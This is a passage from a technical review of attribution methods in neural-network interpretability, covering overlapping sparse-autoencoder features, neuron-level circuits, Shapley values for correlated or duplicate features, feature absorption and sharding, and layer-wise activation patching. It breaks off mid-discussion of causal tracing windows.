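Both combinations use two features with positive strengths. The wrong one has the smaller total strength, 1.5 instead of 2, so training an encoder to keep total strength low would favour it. If every overlap in the Gemma dictionary were at the Welch floor, the guarantee would cover up to about 25 active features, just above the K = 20 that Miller and colleagues chose. Trained dictionaries contain pairs with far higher overlaps, so the guarantee covers far fewer.

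Even when only one combination of features is possible, the encoder has to find it. A standard encoder calculates each feature's activation from a single weighted sum of the entries of x. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple model where features switch on and off independently and x contains some noise. It proves that if f_i is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's direction, no choice of weights, bias and function of the weighted sum gives, for every x, the correct probability that feature i is on.

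The evidence for one feature depends on the others. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less so, even though there is no new direct evidence about the sprinkler. Statisticians call this explaining away. In the three-feature example, once a method has strong evidence that f1 is on at strength 1, it can subtract 0.8 from the reading for f2, which leaves zero.

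Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, has no encoder and makes such adjustments repeatedly for each input. On synthetic data with known features, its advantage over standard encoders grew as the features overlapped more. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, it beat all the autoencoders in the comparison at detecting concepts with single features and at changing one attribute of an entity without changing others. But BeFOND also learns its dictionary by a different rule, so better inference doesn't account for the whole gain on Gemma. Better inference also can't correct wrong directions in a dictionary. In an experiment that Vafaii and colleagues cite, other researchers kept an autoencoder's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with iterative inference, which failed to close the gap in recovering the true features.

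### From active features to credit

Once the encoder has decided which features are active and how strongly, a gradient method assigns the credit. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to x, and the reference is zero, then

score of feature i = z_i × (f_i · g).

Inactive features get nothing. Every active feature gets credit in proportion to its alignment with g, the direction that the output reads.

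Suppose the output is the first coordinate of x, so g = (1, 0), the same direction as f1. If f1 and f2 are both active at strength 1 and the encoder recovers those strengths correctly, their scores are 1 and 0.8. Removing f2 would lower the output by 0.8, which matches its score, so the score isn't leakage.

A reasonable objection is that the later layer may have learned to detect f1, and f2 may affect it only because the two directions happen to overlap. Training does little to remove this overlap if the two features rarely occur together. f2's score would then be misleading about what the layer detects, though it would still be needed to predict the effect of removing f2.

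Comparing inputs can help separate these cases. Suppose the output is zero until the first coordinate exceeds 0.9, and then rises by the excess. With f2 alone, the coordinate is 0.8, so the output and f2's score are both zero. With f1 and f2 together, the output is 0.9, and removing f2 lowers it to 0.1. If f2 has a nonzero score only when f1 is present, f2 probably isn't the feature the layer detects, although the same pattern would appear if the layer required both features.

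Mistakes by the encoder are harder to catch. In the earlier example where f1 and f3 are active, x = (1, 1). If the encoder represents this input as 1.25 × f2 + 0.25 × f3, f2 gets a score of 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, and f1, which accounts for the whole output, gets 0. An ablation would seem to confirm f2's score, because removing the dictionary entry for f2 subtracts (1, 0.75) from x and lowers the output from 1 to 0, matching the score. The removed vector was important to the output, but the property that f2 is supposed to represent was never in the input.

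When the units are dictionary entries, even an exact intervention depends on the same encoder as the attribution score, so the encoder's mistakes affect both. Detecting those mistakes requires independent knowledge of which properties the input has, for example from a synthetic dataset or human labels.

### Training a model to keep features apart

Miller and colleagues try to reduce the overlaps themselves. They start with a theorem about interventions. Suppose the correct output depends on the true strengths z through a matrix A, while the model's output depends on the projected strengths Gz through the same matrix. An experimenter adds δ to the strength of one feature. The squared difference between the two resulting output distributions, averaged over the choice of feature, is at most

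½‖A‖² × ( average of ‖(G − I)z‖² + δ²(d − 1)μ̄ ),

where ‖A‖ is the most that A can lengthen a vector, I is the ideal resolution matrix and μ̄ is the mean squared overlap. The term with (G − I)z is the interference already present before the intervention, and the term with δ² is what the intervention adds. If K randomly chosen features are active, with independent strengths that average zero and have variance σ², the bound becomes ½‖A‖²(d − 1)μ̄(Kσ² + δ²). Lower overlap reduces both kinds of interference at once.

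The Welch bound limits how much the overlap between features can be reduced, because (d − 1)μ̄ is at least d/m − 1. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee perfectly isolated interventions when there are more features than dimensions. It also gives only an upper limit on the mismatch. In a numerical test with 12 features in 8 dimensions, the mismatch was smaller for dictionaries with less overlap, as predicted, but the limits were well above the measured values. The theorem also assumes that the model reads features by projection, which isn't how a TopK encoder works, so the experiments on language models matter more.

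For these, Miller and colleagues took an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and continued its training on worked mathematics problems with a modified objective:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (sum of squared overlaps between features).

Comparing all 65,536 features at every step would have taken too much computation, so each step used a random 1,024 of them. The researchers then froze the directions, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26 so everything had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the language model around it. They made four versions, with λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Overlap fell steadily as λ rose, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, didn't change significantly. Descriptions of the features were about equally good in all four versions.

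One test of interventions used 12 features that stood for male first names and 30 problems about a man or boy. For each ordered pair of names, the feature for the name in the problem was switched off and the feature for the other name was inserted at a fixed strength, giving 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. Ideally, the model would use the new name and otherwise solve the problem as before. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while mathematical accuracy was about the same.

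They also measured side effects, by comparing the text and the active features before and after each swap.

| Penalty λ | Share of original text kept in order (higher is better) | Change in which features were active (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty reduced the side effects slightly, but the two weaker ones increased them, even though they had also reduced the overlap. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that less overlap always means less interference. The improvement in name swapping is much clearer, but a name has no bearing on the arithmetic, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, so the test doesn't show what would happen if someone changed a feature the answer depended on. The method also produces a different model, whose features may be easier to separate, rather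 than correcting attribution scores for an existing one.

Some overlaps may be worth keeping. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes research in which language models represent the months of the year as a loop and the years of history as a smooth curve. If twelve months are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring months are 30 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.87. This overlap reflects how close the months are in the calendar, and a penalty that pushed them apart would distort that relationship. When an output depends on the month, it may be better to score the whole circle as one unit than to divide the credit between January and February.

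### Neurons as units

Scoring neurons is one way to avoid the encoder's mistakes. Each neuron is its own axis in the space of an MLP's activations, so the neurons' directions are perpendicular and G is the identity matrix. The network has already computed each neuron's activation, so it doesn't have to be estimated.

Each neuron adds a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, 14,336 neurons per layer write into 4,096 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular to each other. A later component that reads one neuron's output will also pick up some of the others', and a gradient score will credit those neurons too, because they do affect the component.

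A perpendicular axis can also have more than one meaning. If the two dimensions of the earlier example were neurons, f1 would activate only neuron 1, while f2 would activate neuron 1 at 0.8 and neuron 2 at 0.6. Even if both neurons' scores were exactly right, neuron 1's score wouldn't show whether its credit was due to f1 or f2. Researchers who turned to sparse autoencoders expected a behaviour to involve many neurons but only a few learned features.

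In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation on subject-verb agreement, for example whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". They ranked units by attribution score, kept the top k as the circuit and replaced the rest with their average activations. With a good circuit, the model's preference for the right verb remains when everything else is replaced and disappears when the circuit itself is replaced. The smaller the k that achieves this, the sparser the circuit.

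Two choices had made neurons look worse than they are. The first was what to count as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output, which its last matrix produces by mixing the neurons together. Circuits made of actual neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from that output. The second was the attribution method. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features with integrated gradients, but about the same size with relevance patching. With relevance patching, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect circuit, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Results for two Gemma models were broadly similar.

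The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the scoring method. If integrated gradients gives high scores to neurons that contribute little, a researcher has to include them to reach the ones that matter, and the behaviour looks more distributed than it is. But subject-verb agreement is a simple, well-studied task, and a short list of neurons may still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 by hand that had particularly meaningful descriptions.

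Those 23 fell into groups for concepts such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states, but suppressing the "state" group didn't change its top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron associated with saying capitals made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

### Do neurons have one job?

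If most neurons had a single clear meaning, researchers could attribute behaviour to neurons and know what the scores referred to. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most do, although he had helped to establish the opposite view. He looked at neurons' "poles", meaning their positive and negative activations taken separately. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

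He explains neurons that seem to mix unrelated things by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones as training goes on. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In his reading, an image neuron famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V-shapes. He also re-examined a well-known circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons. This would be superposition if later neurons recovered the car from that combination, but he found that none did.

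For attribution, this would make errors more likely to come from a neuron's label than from its score. If the V-shape neuron gets credit for the output "cat", the score may be correct, but someone who has labelled it a car neuron will conclude that the network confuses cats with cars.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Including weak activations adds related meanings, so a neuron for the Titanic also responds to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. His 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of neurons, but it studied a different model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, which is a fairer comparison with the 1.7% than the 90% figure is. Better tools have evidently made a large difference,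 although the definition of an interpretable neuron may have changed too.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. *Hindustan Times* also reports his concern that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron may do something quite different in combination with others.

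The objection about definitions is hard to settle with examples, because a sufficiently general description can cover almost anything. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using language models to break a neuron's behaviour into small testable conditions and then grouping them by meaning. In one case it separates a neuron's responses to causation from its responses to prepositions. Whether such a neuron has one job or two depends on how broadly one describes the job. For attribution, it would be more useful to test whether the description predicts when the neuron is active and what removing it does. Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, partly applies this test. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, it divides a neuron's role by context and by the reason for its response, finds only one such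 combination for most neurons, and reports that automatically written explanations predict the neurons' behaviour.

Nanda's point about combinations is more serious for attribution, because labelling each neuron correctly doesn't reveal its joint effects with others. The seriousness of this problem depends partly on how many neurons are involved. The follow-up paper found that a model with 35 billion parameters needs only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in its selected experts (the parts of the network it activates for a given token) to keep its prediction loss within 2.9% of normal. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token because it has far more of them.

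That is far more than the about 200 neurons in the agreement circuits. The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues explained a single contrast, such as "is" versus "are", while inneratom-ai preserved the model's predictions as a whole. Attribution to neurons is therefore easiest to manage for narrow questions. For a broad question, even if every neuron were perfectly labelled, there would still be thousands of scores to interpret, along with all the ways the neurons might act together.

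## Features that duplicate each other or occur together

Two units with perpendicular directions can still behave similarly, because they are active on the same inputs or because either can substitute for the other. It can then be hard to decide which one to credit, however well the encoder separates their directions.

### When either unit is enough

Suppose a later layer computes y = min(1, a + b), and the activations a and b are both 1, so the output is 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1. If both start at 0, restoring either one raises the output to 1. The gradient at (1, 1) is 0 for both units, because a small change in either keeps the sum above 1. Integrated gradients averages the gradient as both units move from 0 to 1 together. That gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each unit gets 0.5. Shapley values, a method from game theory, also give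 each unit 0.5.

As with the product of two activations, each number is right for a different question. The removal effect of 0 means the network can do without either unit while the other works, and the restoration effect of 1 means each unit is sufficient by itself. The gradient of 0 describes only small changes at the current activations, and the scores of 0.5 again split the total equally. Someone who removed one unit at a time might wrongly conclude that neither matters, as can happen when softmax redistributes attention.

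Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, built such duplicates for a trained image classifier. They optimised two patches on a background of noise until either patch alone produced the same output as both together. They then measured the correlation, across images, between the credit a method gave to one patch and the credit it gave to the other. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, scored −0.68 because it tends to select one patch and drop the other. This is reasonable if the goal is to find a sufficient region, but the result doesn't show that the other patch would also be sufficient.

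Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, had the highest correlation, 0.70, so it seemed to share the credit well. In a separate test, however, it gave 0.70 of the credit to a patch designed to have no effect on the output. Khakzar and colleagues therefore warn that a method may credit both duplicates simply because it credits everything.

### Shapley values and missing features

To compute Shapley values, imagine that the units join the network one at a time. Each unit gets the amount by which the output rises when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, a adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins after b, so its average is 0.5. For M units, if v(S) is the output when only the units in the set S are present, the score of unit j is

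φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × ( v(S and j) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain j. The scores add up to the total change in output, and a unit that never changes v gets 0. The number of sets doubles with every additional unit, so SHAP, the usual software, estimates the values when there are many.

A unit with a positive score can still be unnecessary. *Null importance* (2026) makes this point about values that measure predictive accuracy. A feature that is redundant in the full model may still improve predictions in smaller sets of features that lack its duplicate.

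A network can't run with a missing input, so computing v(S) requires filling in the features outside S. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for Shapley values, distinguishes two ways to do this. Marginal Shapley values take the missing features from other examples in the data, regardless of the values of the known features. Conditional Shapley values fill them in with values that are plausible given the known ones.

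The choice between marginal and conditional filling matters when a model uses only one of two correlated features. Let the output be y = a, and let b be an exact copy of a that no later layer uses. Both are 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, so the average output is 0.5. On an input where both are 1, suppose only b is known. Marginal filling draws a from the whole dataset, so the expected output stays at 0.5 and b adds nothing. Conditional filling draws a only from inputs where b = 1, so a is also 1 and the expected output rises by 0.5. If a is known first, the output is already 1 and b adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, conditional filling gives b a credit of ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25, the same as a.

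| Shapley values on an input where a = b = 1 | min(1, a + b): unit a | min(1, a + b): unit b | y = a: unit a | y = a: unit b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores in each network add up to 0.5 because the output is 0.5 above its average. The copy needn't be exact. If b matches a on 90% of inputs, the conditional values for y = a are 0.3 for a and 0.2 for b. As *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains, fixing one correlated variable changes the distribution of the others, which alters how credit is assigned.

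### Is credit for an ignored feature an error?

An attribution method that credits a feature the model doesn't use could mislead an engineer who is debugging the model, because changing that feature cannot alter the output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of body mass index and weight, which are strongly correlated. Marginal Shapley values can show which of the two a model uses, while conditional Shapley values tend to spread the credit over both.

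Defenders of the conditional version have a different purpose, which is to show how a model depends on the information each feature carries. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses that version, cites this view. Learning that b = 1 does help someone predict the output. Defenders also object that marginal filling combines values that never occur together, such as a very high weight with a very low body mass index. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots these combinations for two correlated inputs, and some lie well outside the training data, where the model's behaviour may have little practical relevance.

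*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither version is better in general. One works better in its credit risk example and the other in its biological discovery example. Sarpong and Commey note that at least four distinct quantities are called Shapley values, and recommend that authors state which one they computed. How clear people find a version is a poor guide to whether to use it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws every missing feature independently, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

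Claims about where a network computes its output are claims about the model, so crediting a copy that the network doesn't read is leakage. The objection to impossible inputs still applies inside a network, because setting a to 0 while b stays at 1 may create a state that the network never produces. But if a and b are always equal on natural inputs, y = a and y = min(1, a + b) give the same output on all of them, so only an unnatural state can distinguish the two networks. This is why their conditional values in the table are identical. If a and b are not perfectly correlated, an experimenter can look for natural inputs on which they differ and test those first.

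### Correlated inputs and retrained networks

Correlation also affects which function a network learns. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, using artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 460 ocean cells. They gave every cell its own nonlinear function and added up the results to get the target, so they knew each cell's true contribution. They made nine versions of the data with increasingly strong correlation between cells and used four sizes of training set, from 1,000 to 1 million maps. They trained ten networks on each combination, 360 in all.

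Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between attribution scores and the true contributions, but with the smaller training sets, agreement varied much more from case to case. With 1 million maps, the scores closely matched the true contributions at every level of correlation. SHAP and a simpler method, input times gradient, behaved similarly.

To find the cause, Krell and colleagues tested whether the scores still predicted how each network responded to changes in its own input. Stronger correlation barely affected how well the scores did this, so they concluded that the scores described the networks about as well as before and that the networks had learned different functions. If neighbouring cells are nearly the same temperature, one network can rely on a cell and another on the cell beside it, and both can predict equally well. A score could then describe either network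 accurately but be wrong about which parts of the ocean matter.

The researchers also found that adding up the SHAP scores of the cells in a block gave nearly the same result as scoring the block as one unit. They take this as a sign that correlation hadn't made SHAP less accurate, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The target was a sum of separate functions, and the two calculations must agree for any network that has learned such a sum. They may not agree for networks with strong interactions. In earlier work by Krell and others on a fog-forecasting network, block size made a major difference, and some block sizes led to opposite descriptions of the model's behaviour.

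*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that even conditional SHAP can rank two correlated features in opposite orders for equally good models if the features have equal causal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal graph. Krell and colleagues suggest training several networks and comparing their attributions. In their data, the attributions matched the truth on the same samples where they matched one another. This comparison is harder inside a language model because separate sets of neurons can produce the same behaviour.

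### Suppressor variables and salient features

A feature can also improve a network's predictions even if it carries no information about the answer on its own. Suppose x₁ is the quantity to be predicted plus some noise, and x₂ is a separate measurement of the same noise. x₂ alone doesn't help predict the quantity, but x₁ − x₂ equals it exactly, so the best model uses both. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable.

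Removing x₂ makes the model's output worse, so x₂ deserves credit, and that credit isn't leakage. But the credit doesn't imply that x₂ contains information about the target. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem, because x₂ is still useful once x₁ is known.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods can distinguish informative features from uninformative ones. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help tell them apart, but it could act as a suppressor because a network might need to filter it out. In the third, no training image had a watermark.

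The networks trained with the useful watermark relied on it. Their AUROC (a classification measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.92 when the watermark followed the same pattern in the test images as in training, and 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. If attributions reflect what a network has learned, the watermark should have received much more credit in these networks than in the others.

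Attribution methods gave a watermark only slightly more credit in networks for which it was a clue than in networks for which it wasn't. Across five methods, pixels under a watermark got about twice the average credit in every training condition, and the same pixels got about the average when the watermark was absent. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark was a clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark got the most credit in networks trained only on images without one.

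Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to salience, meaning strong visual features such as brightness and sharp edges. In support, they reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low, and retrained the networks. The pictures still showed the same scenes, but Gradient SHAP and one form of layer-wise relevance propagation now gave the bright watermark less credit than the same area without it. Both methods depend on the size of the input value as well as on the network's response to it.

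The measure used in these tests takes absolute values, so it can't show whether a watermark counted for "dog" or against it. The watermark also deserves some credit if the network uses it to clean up the picture, even though it isn't a clue. Still, the amount of credit on the watermark showed almost nothing about whether a network had learned to rely on it as a clue. Scores for internal units may have the same weakness, since attribution patching can also give a very active unit a high score when its gradient is modest.

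### SHAP on the features of a language model

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed published a test of this kind on internal features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 7 of GPT-2 small and trained two classifiers to predict from those features whether a film review was positive. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the features. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the difference between a feature's activation and its average.

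For the linear classifier, all three methods give algebraically identical scores. For the small network, their rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. To check the scores, the researchers changed one feature at a time and measured the effect on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. When they increased the features, the scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and did not predict its direction (correlations of −0.16 to −0.03).

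Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right features. But the low correlations don't necessarily mean that the methods described the classifier badly. The scores explain a classifier trained on GPT-2's features, whereas the interventions measure GPT-2 itself. The classifier can use any feature that tends to occur in positive reviews, including features that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". If the classifier relies on such a feature, an accurate score for it would be high, even though changing the feature in GPT-2 wouldn't affect that choice. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately scored the classifier but intervened on GPT-2, because people who train classifiers on features usually want to learn about the language model.

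Another test measured how well attribution scores picked out the features whose activations changed when a sentence was edited. SHAP scored 0.79 when an emotional clause was added to a neutral sentence and 0.52 when the only emotional word was deleted from a sentence, where 0.5 is chance. The correlation between SHAP scores and the effects of ablating features was 0.54 after additions and 0.25 after deletions.

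The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Part of the explanation may simply be that a feature the deletion has switched off has no activation left to score.

### How dictionaries create duplicates

Sparse autoencoders also create duplicates of their own. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses two well-known patterns. In feature splitting, a general concept such as mathematics splits into several entries, for example algebra and geometry. Feature absorption produces the gaps described earlier, for example when a "starts with S" entry stays inactive on "short".

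Training encourages both because it penalises activity on each input separately. Suppose the word "short" has a component of size 3 in the direction for the initial S, and a perpendicular component of size 4 for everything else about the word. Two separate entries can represent this with activations of 3 and 4, a total of 7. A single entry for "short" that points in the combined direction needs an activation of only 5, by Pythagoras. The usual penalties favour the single entry because it reconstructs the same vector with less total activity and one active entry instead of two.

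A combined entry changes which feature gets the credit. Suppose a later layer depends only on the direction for the initial S, so the word's true contribution is 3. With separate entries, "starts with S" gets all 3. With the combined entry, "starts with S" is inactive and gets 0, while "short" gets 5 × 0.6 = 3. Ablating the "short" entry would confirm its score, but someone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model used the whole word rather than just its first letter.

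In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe another pattern, which they call feature sharding, where two features (shards) add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction but are active in different contexts. (They are not the Zhang and Wang who measured errors in attribution patching.) A dictionary might have one entry for colour in descriptions of women and another for colour in another setting, but no entry for colour in general.

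One dictionary for the small language model Pythia-160M has an entry that is active around "the" and another that is active around possessives such as "whose". Their output directions have a cosine of 0.74. In the researchers' sample, the first was active 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were active at the same position only 7 times. Adding either direction at positions where neither entry was active raised the model's score for the word "aim", by an average of 0.56 for the first and 0.61 for the second. Shards like these therefore have similar directions but rarely occur together, so a resolution matrix would look very different depending on whether distance was based on direction or co-occurrence.

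In the median of more than 600 autoencoders, the quarter of entries with the largest share of total activation had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active entry. Two entries counted as near-duplicates if their output directions had a cosine above 0.7. The entries that receive the most credit are therefore especially likely to have a duplicate. In a broader analysis of pairs with similar directions, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions, as in sharding, and in 15.3% one entry's active positions fell mostly within the other's. Most of the pairs fitted neither description.

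When a concept is split into shards and only one is active on a given input, ablating that shard removes the concept's whole effect and so reveals its importance on that input. Averaging over inputs divides the credit among the shards. If five shards each produce the whole effect on a different fifth of the prompts, each gets only about a fifth of the average credit, so a concept that matters on every input may fall below the cut-off for a circuit.

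### A penalty for inconsistency

Jin and colleagues add a penalty that compares inputs. For each entry i, they find the entry j with the most similar direction, and add

cos² × ( size of i's activations over the batch + size of j's activations over the batch ),

where cos is the cosine between the two directions (counted as zero if negative) and size is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a concept has strength 1 on 100 inputs. If one entry always represents it, the size is √100 = 10. If two entries handle 50 inputs each, the sizes are √50 + √50, or about 14.1. An ordinary sparsity penalty is the same in both cases because each input has one active entry. The squared cosine keeps the penalty from merging concepts with nothing in common.

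The researchers tested this on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 entries and five training runs per method. The absorption rate measures how often the general entry for a first letter fails to activate and a specific entry activates instead. The number of entries per letter measures splitting and is ideally 1.

| Method | Absorption rate | Entries per letter | Preservation of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
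| Standard (Batch TopK) | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.962 |
| Penalty on similar directions (OrtSAE) | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.962 |
| Nested dictionaries (Matryoshka) | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.960 |
| Consistency penalty (C²R) | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.963 |

The consistency penalty removed about two thirds of the absorption without harming reconstruction. Nested dictionaries removed more but slightly reduced accuracy. The evidence on splitting is less clear, because the 95% confidence intervals for the standard method and the new one overlap. The underlying theorem also holds only under a condition that 88.1% of the absorption pairs met.

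The penalty also raised a *SAEBench* score from 0.0045 to 0.0226, while nested dictionaries reached 0.0370. This score is an ablation's effect on the intended concept minus its side effects on other concepts. Despite the large relative improvements, all three scores are close to zero, so the ablations still had little effect specific to the intended concept. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty might also suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

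### Scoring groups of features

Another option is to keep the duplicates and score them together. If a and b count as one unit in min(1, a + b), removing the group lowers the output by 1, restoring it raises the output by 1, and integrated gradients gives it a score of 1. Only the gradient at (1, 1) is still 0. The methods gave different results mostly because they divided credit differently between two units that can replace each other, and a group score doesn't require dividing it.

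Krell and colleagues found the same benefit with real correlations. Agreement with the true contributions rose substantially when they scored blocks of 2 by 2 cells instead of single cells, which means that much of the disagreement had been about how to divide credit between immediate neighbours. For shards, adding up the scores of entries with similar output directions would restore the credit that averaging had divided.

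A group score doesn't show what each feature contributes. The group of a and b scores 1 both in the network y = min(1, a + b) and in the network y = a, where b does nothing. To disable the behaviour, an engineer would have to remove both units in the first network but only a in the second. Opposing effects within a group can also cancel, so it helps to report the sum of its members' absolute scores as well.

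A group score also reflects causal influence only if the method behind it measures causal influence. In *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose BlockCIR, which scores a set of correlated features by how consistently they rise and fall with the model's output. It avoids counting duplicates twice and doesn't require running the model on altered inputs. But a copy of an important feature rises and falls with the output just as the original does, even if the model never uses the copy. BlockCIR would therefore give an unused copy a perfect score when scoring it alone.

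Scoring features in groups also requires a way to choose the groups. Krell and colleagues point out that any threshold for how much correlation is enough is partly subjective, and that distant parts of the ocean can be correlated too, so a block of neighbouring cells may leave out relevant members. Inside a language model, grouping by co-occurrence would miss shards, which are rarely active together, while grouping by direction would catch shards but miss perpendicular features that always occur together. Different block sizes produced opposite explanations of the fog-forecasting network, so it makes sense to repeat the scoring with several groupings and then remove and restore the members of any important group one at a time.

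## Neighbouring layers and token positions

Neighbouring layers of a language model share credit because of how the network is built, unlike duplicate features, which share it because training made them similar. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so patching the stream after layer 6 also restores what earlier layers added at that position. Layer 6 can therefore get a high score even if it contributed nothing.

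### The running sum and one layer's contribution

An experimenter can patch either the whole residual stream after a layer or only what that layer adds to it. Suppose that at one position layers 4, 5 and 6 each add 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the output is the sum of these contributions divided by 3. Suppose also that each layer takes its information from other positions, which the patch leaves unchanged, so restoring one layer's contribution doesn't change the others.

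| What the experimenter patches | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own contribution | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| The state after the layer | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Patching the state gives layers 7 and 8 full credit even though they do nothing. In the resolution matrix for state patching, the column for layer 4 is zero before layer 4 and constant from layer 4 onward. Subtracting each layer's score from the next layer's recovers the true contributions here, but only because the output is linear.

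Patching a layer's own contribution is more specific, though it can still credit a layer for work done by earlier layers. Layer 5 computes its clean output from a clean input, so if layer 4 recognised a landmark and layer 5 only amplified the signal, patching layer 5's contribution also restores information that layer 4 produced.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested six language models on simple tasks such as forming plurals. On tasks where adding a vector to the activations steered the model well, patching the residual stream at particular layers fully restored performance. Nadaf describes this as causal localisation, but full recovery at a layer shows only that the necessary information was present by that layer, and an earlier layer may have produced it.

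Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, studied models that answer questions about medical images and can be misled by accompanying text. They replaced hidden states near the answer with states from a run without the misleading text. In a model with 36 layers, the scores for this replacement were high in layers 12 to 17, but also in the deepest layers, 32 to 35, where removing single attention heads had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues attribute the high late scores to many components forming the output together. A simpler explanation is that the state at the answer position is almost the output by then, so restoring it restores the answer regardless of which layers computed the answer.

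### Causal tracing and its windows

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The method, as Zhang and Nanda describe it, adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower"), which disrupts the answer. It then restores clean activations in one place at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability comes back. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. (Whether this is also the best place to edit a fact is a separate question.)

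This result came from restoring the MLP outputs of several adjacent layers together and moving this window through the network. A window can reveal layers that matter only in combination. Suppose the output in the earlier example is 1 when layers 4, 5 and 6 are all restored, and 0 otherwise. The table compares this network with one whose output depends only on layer 5.

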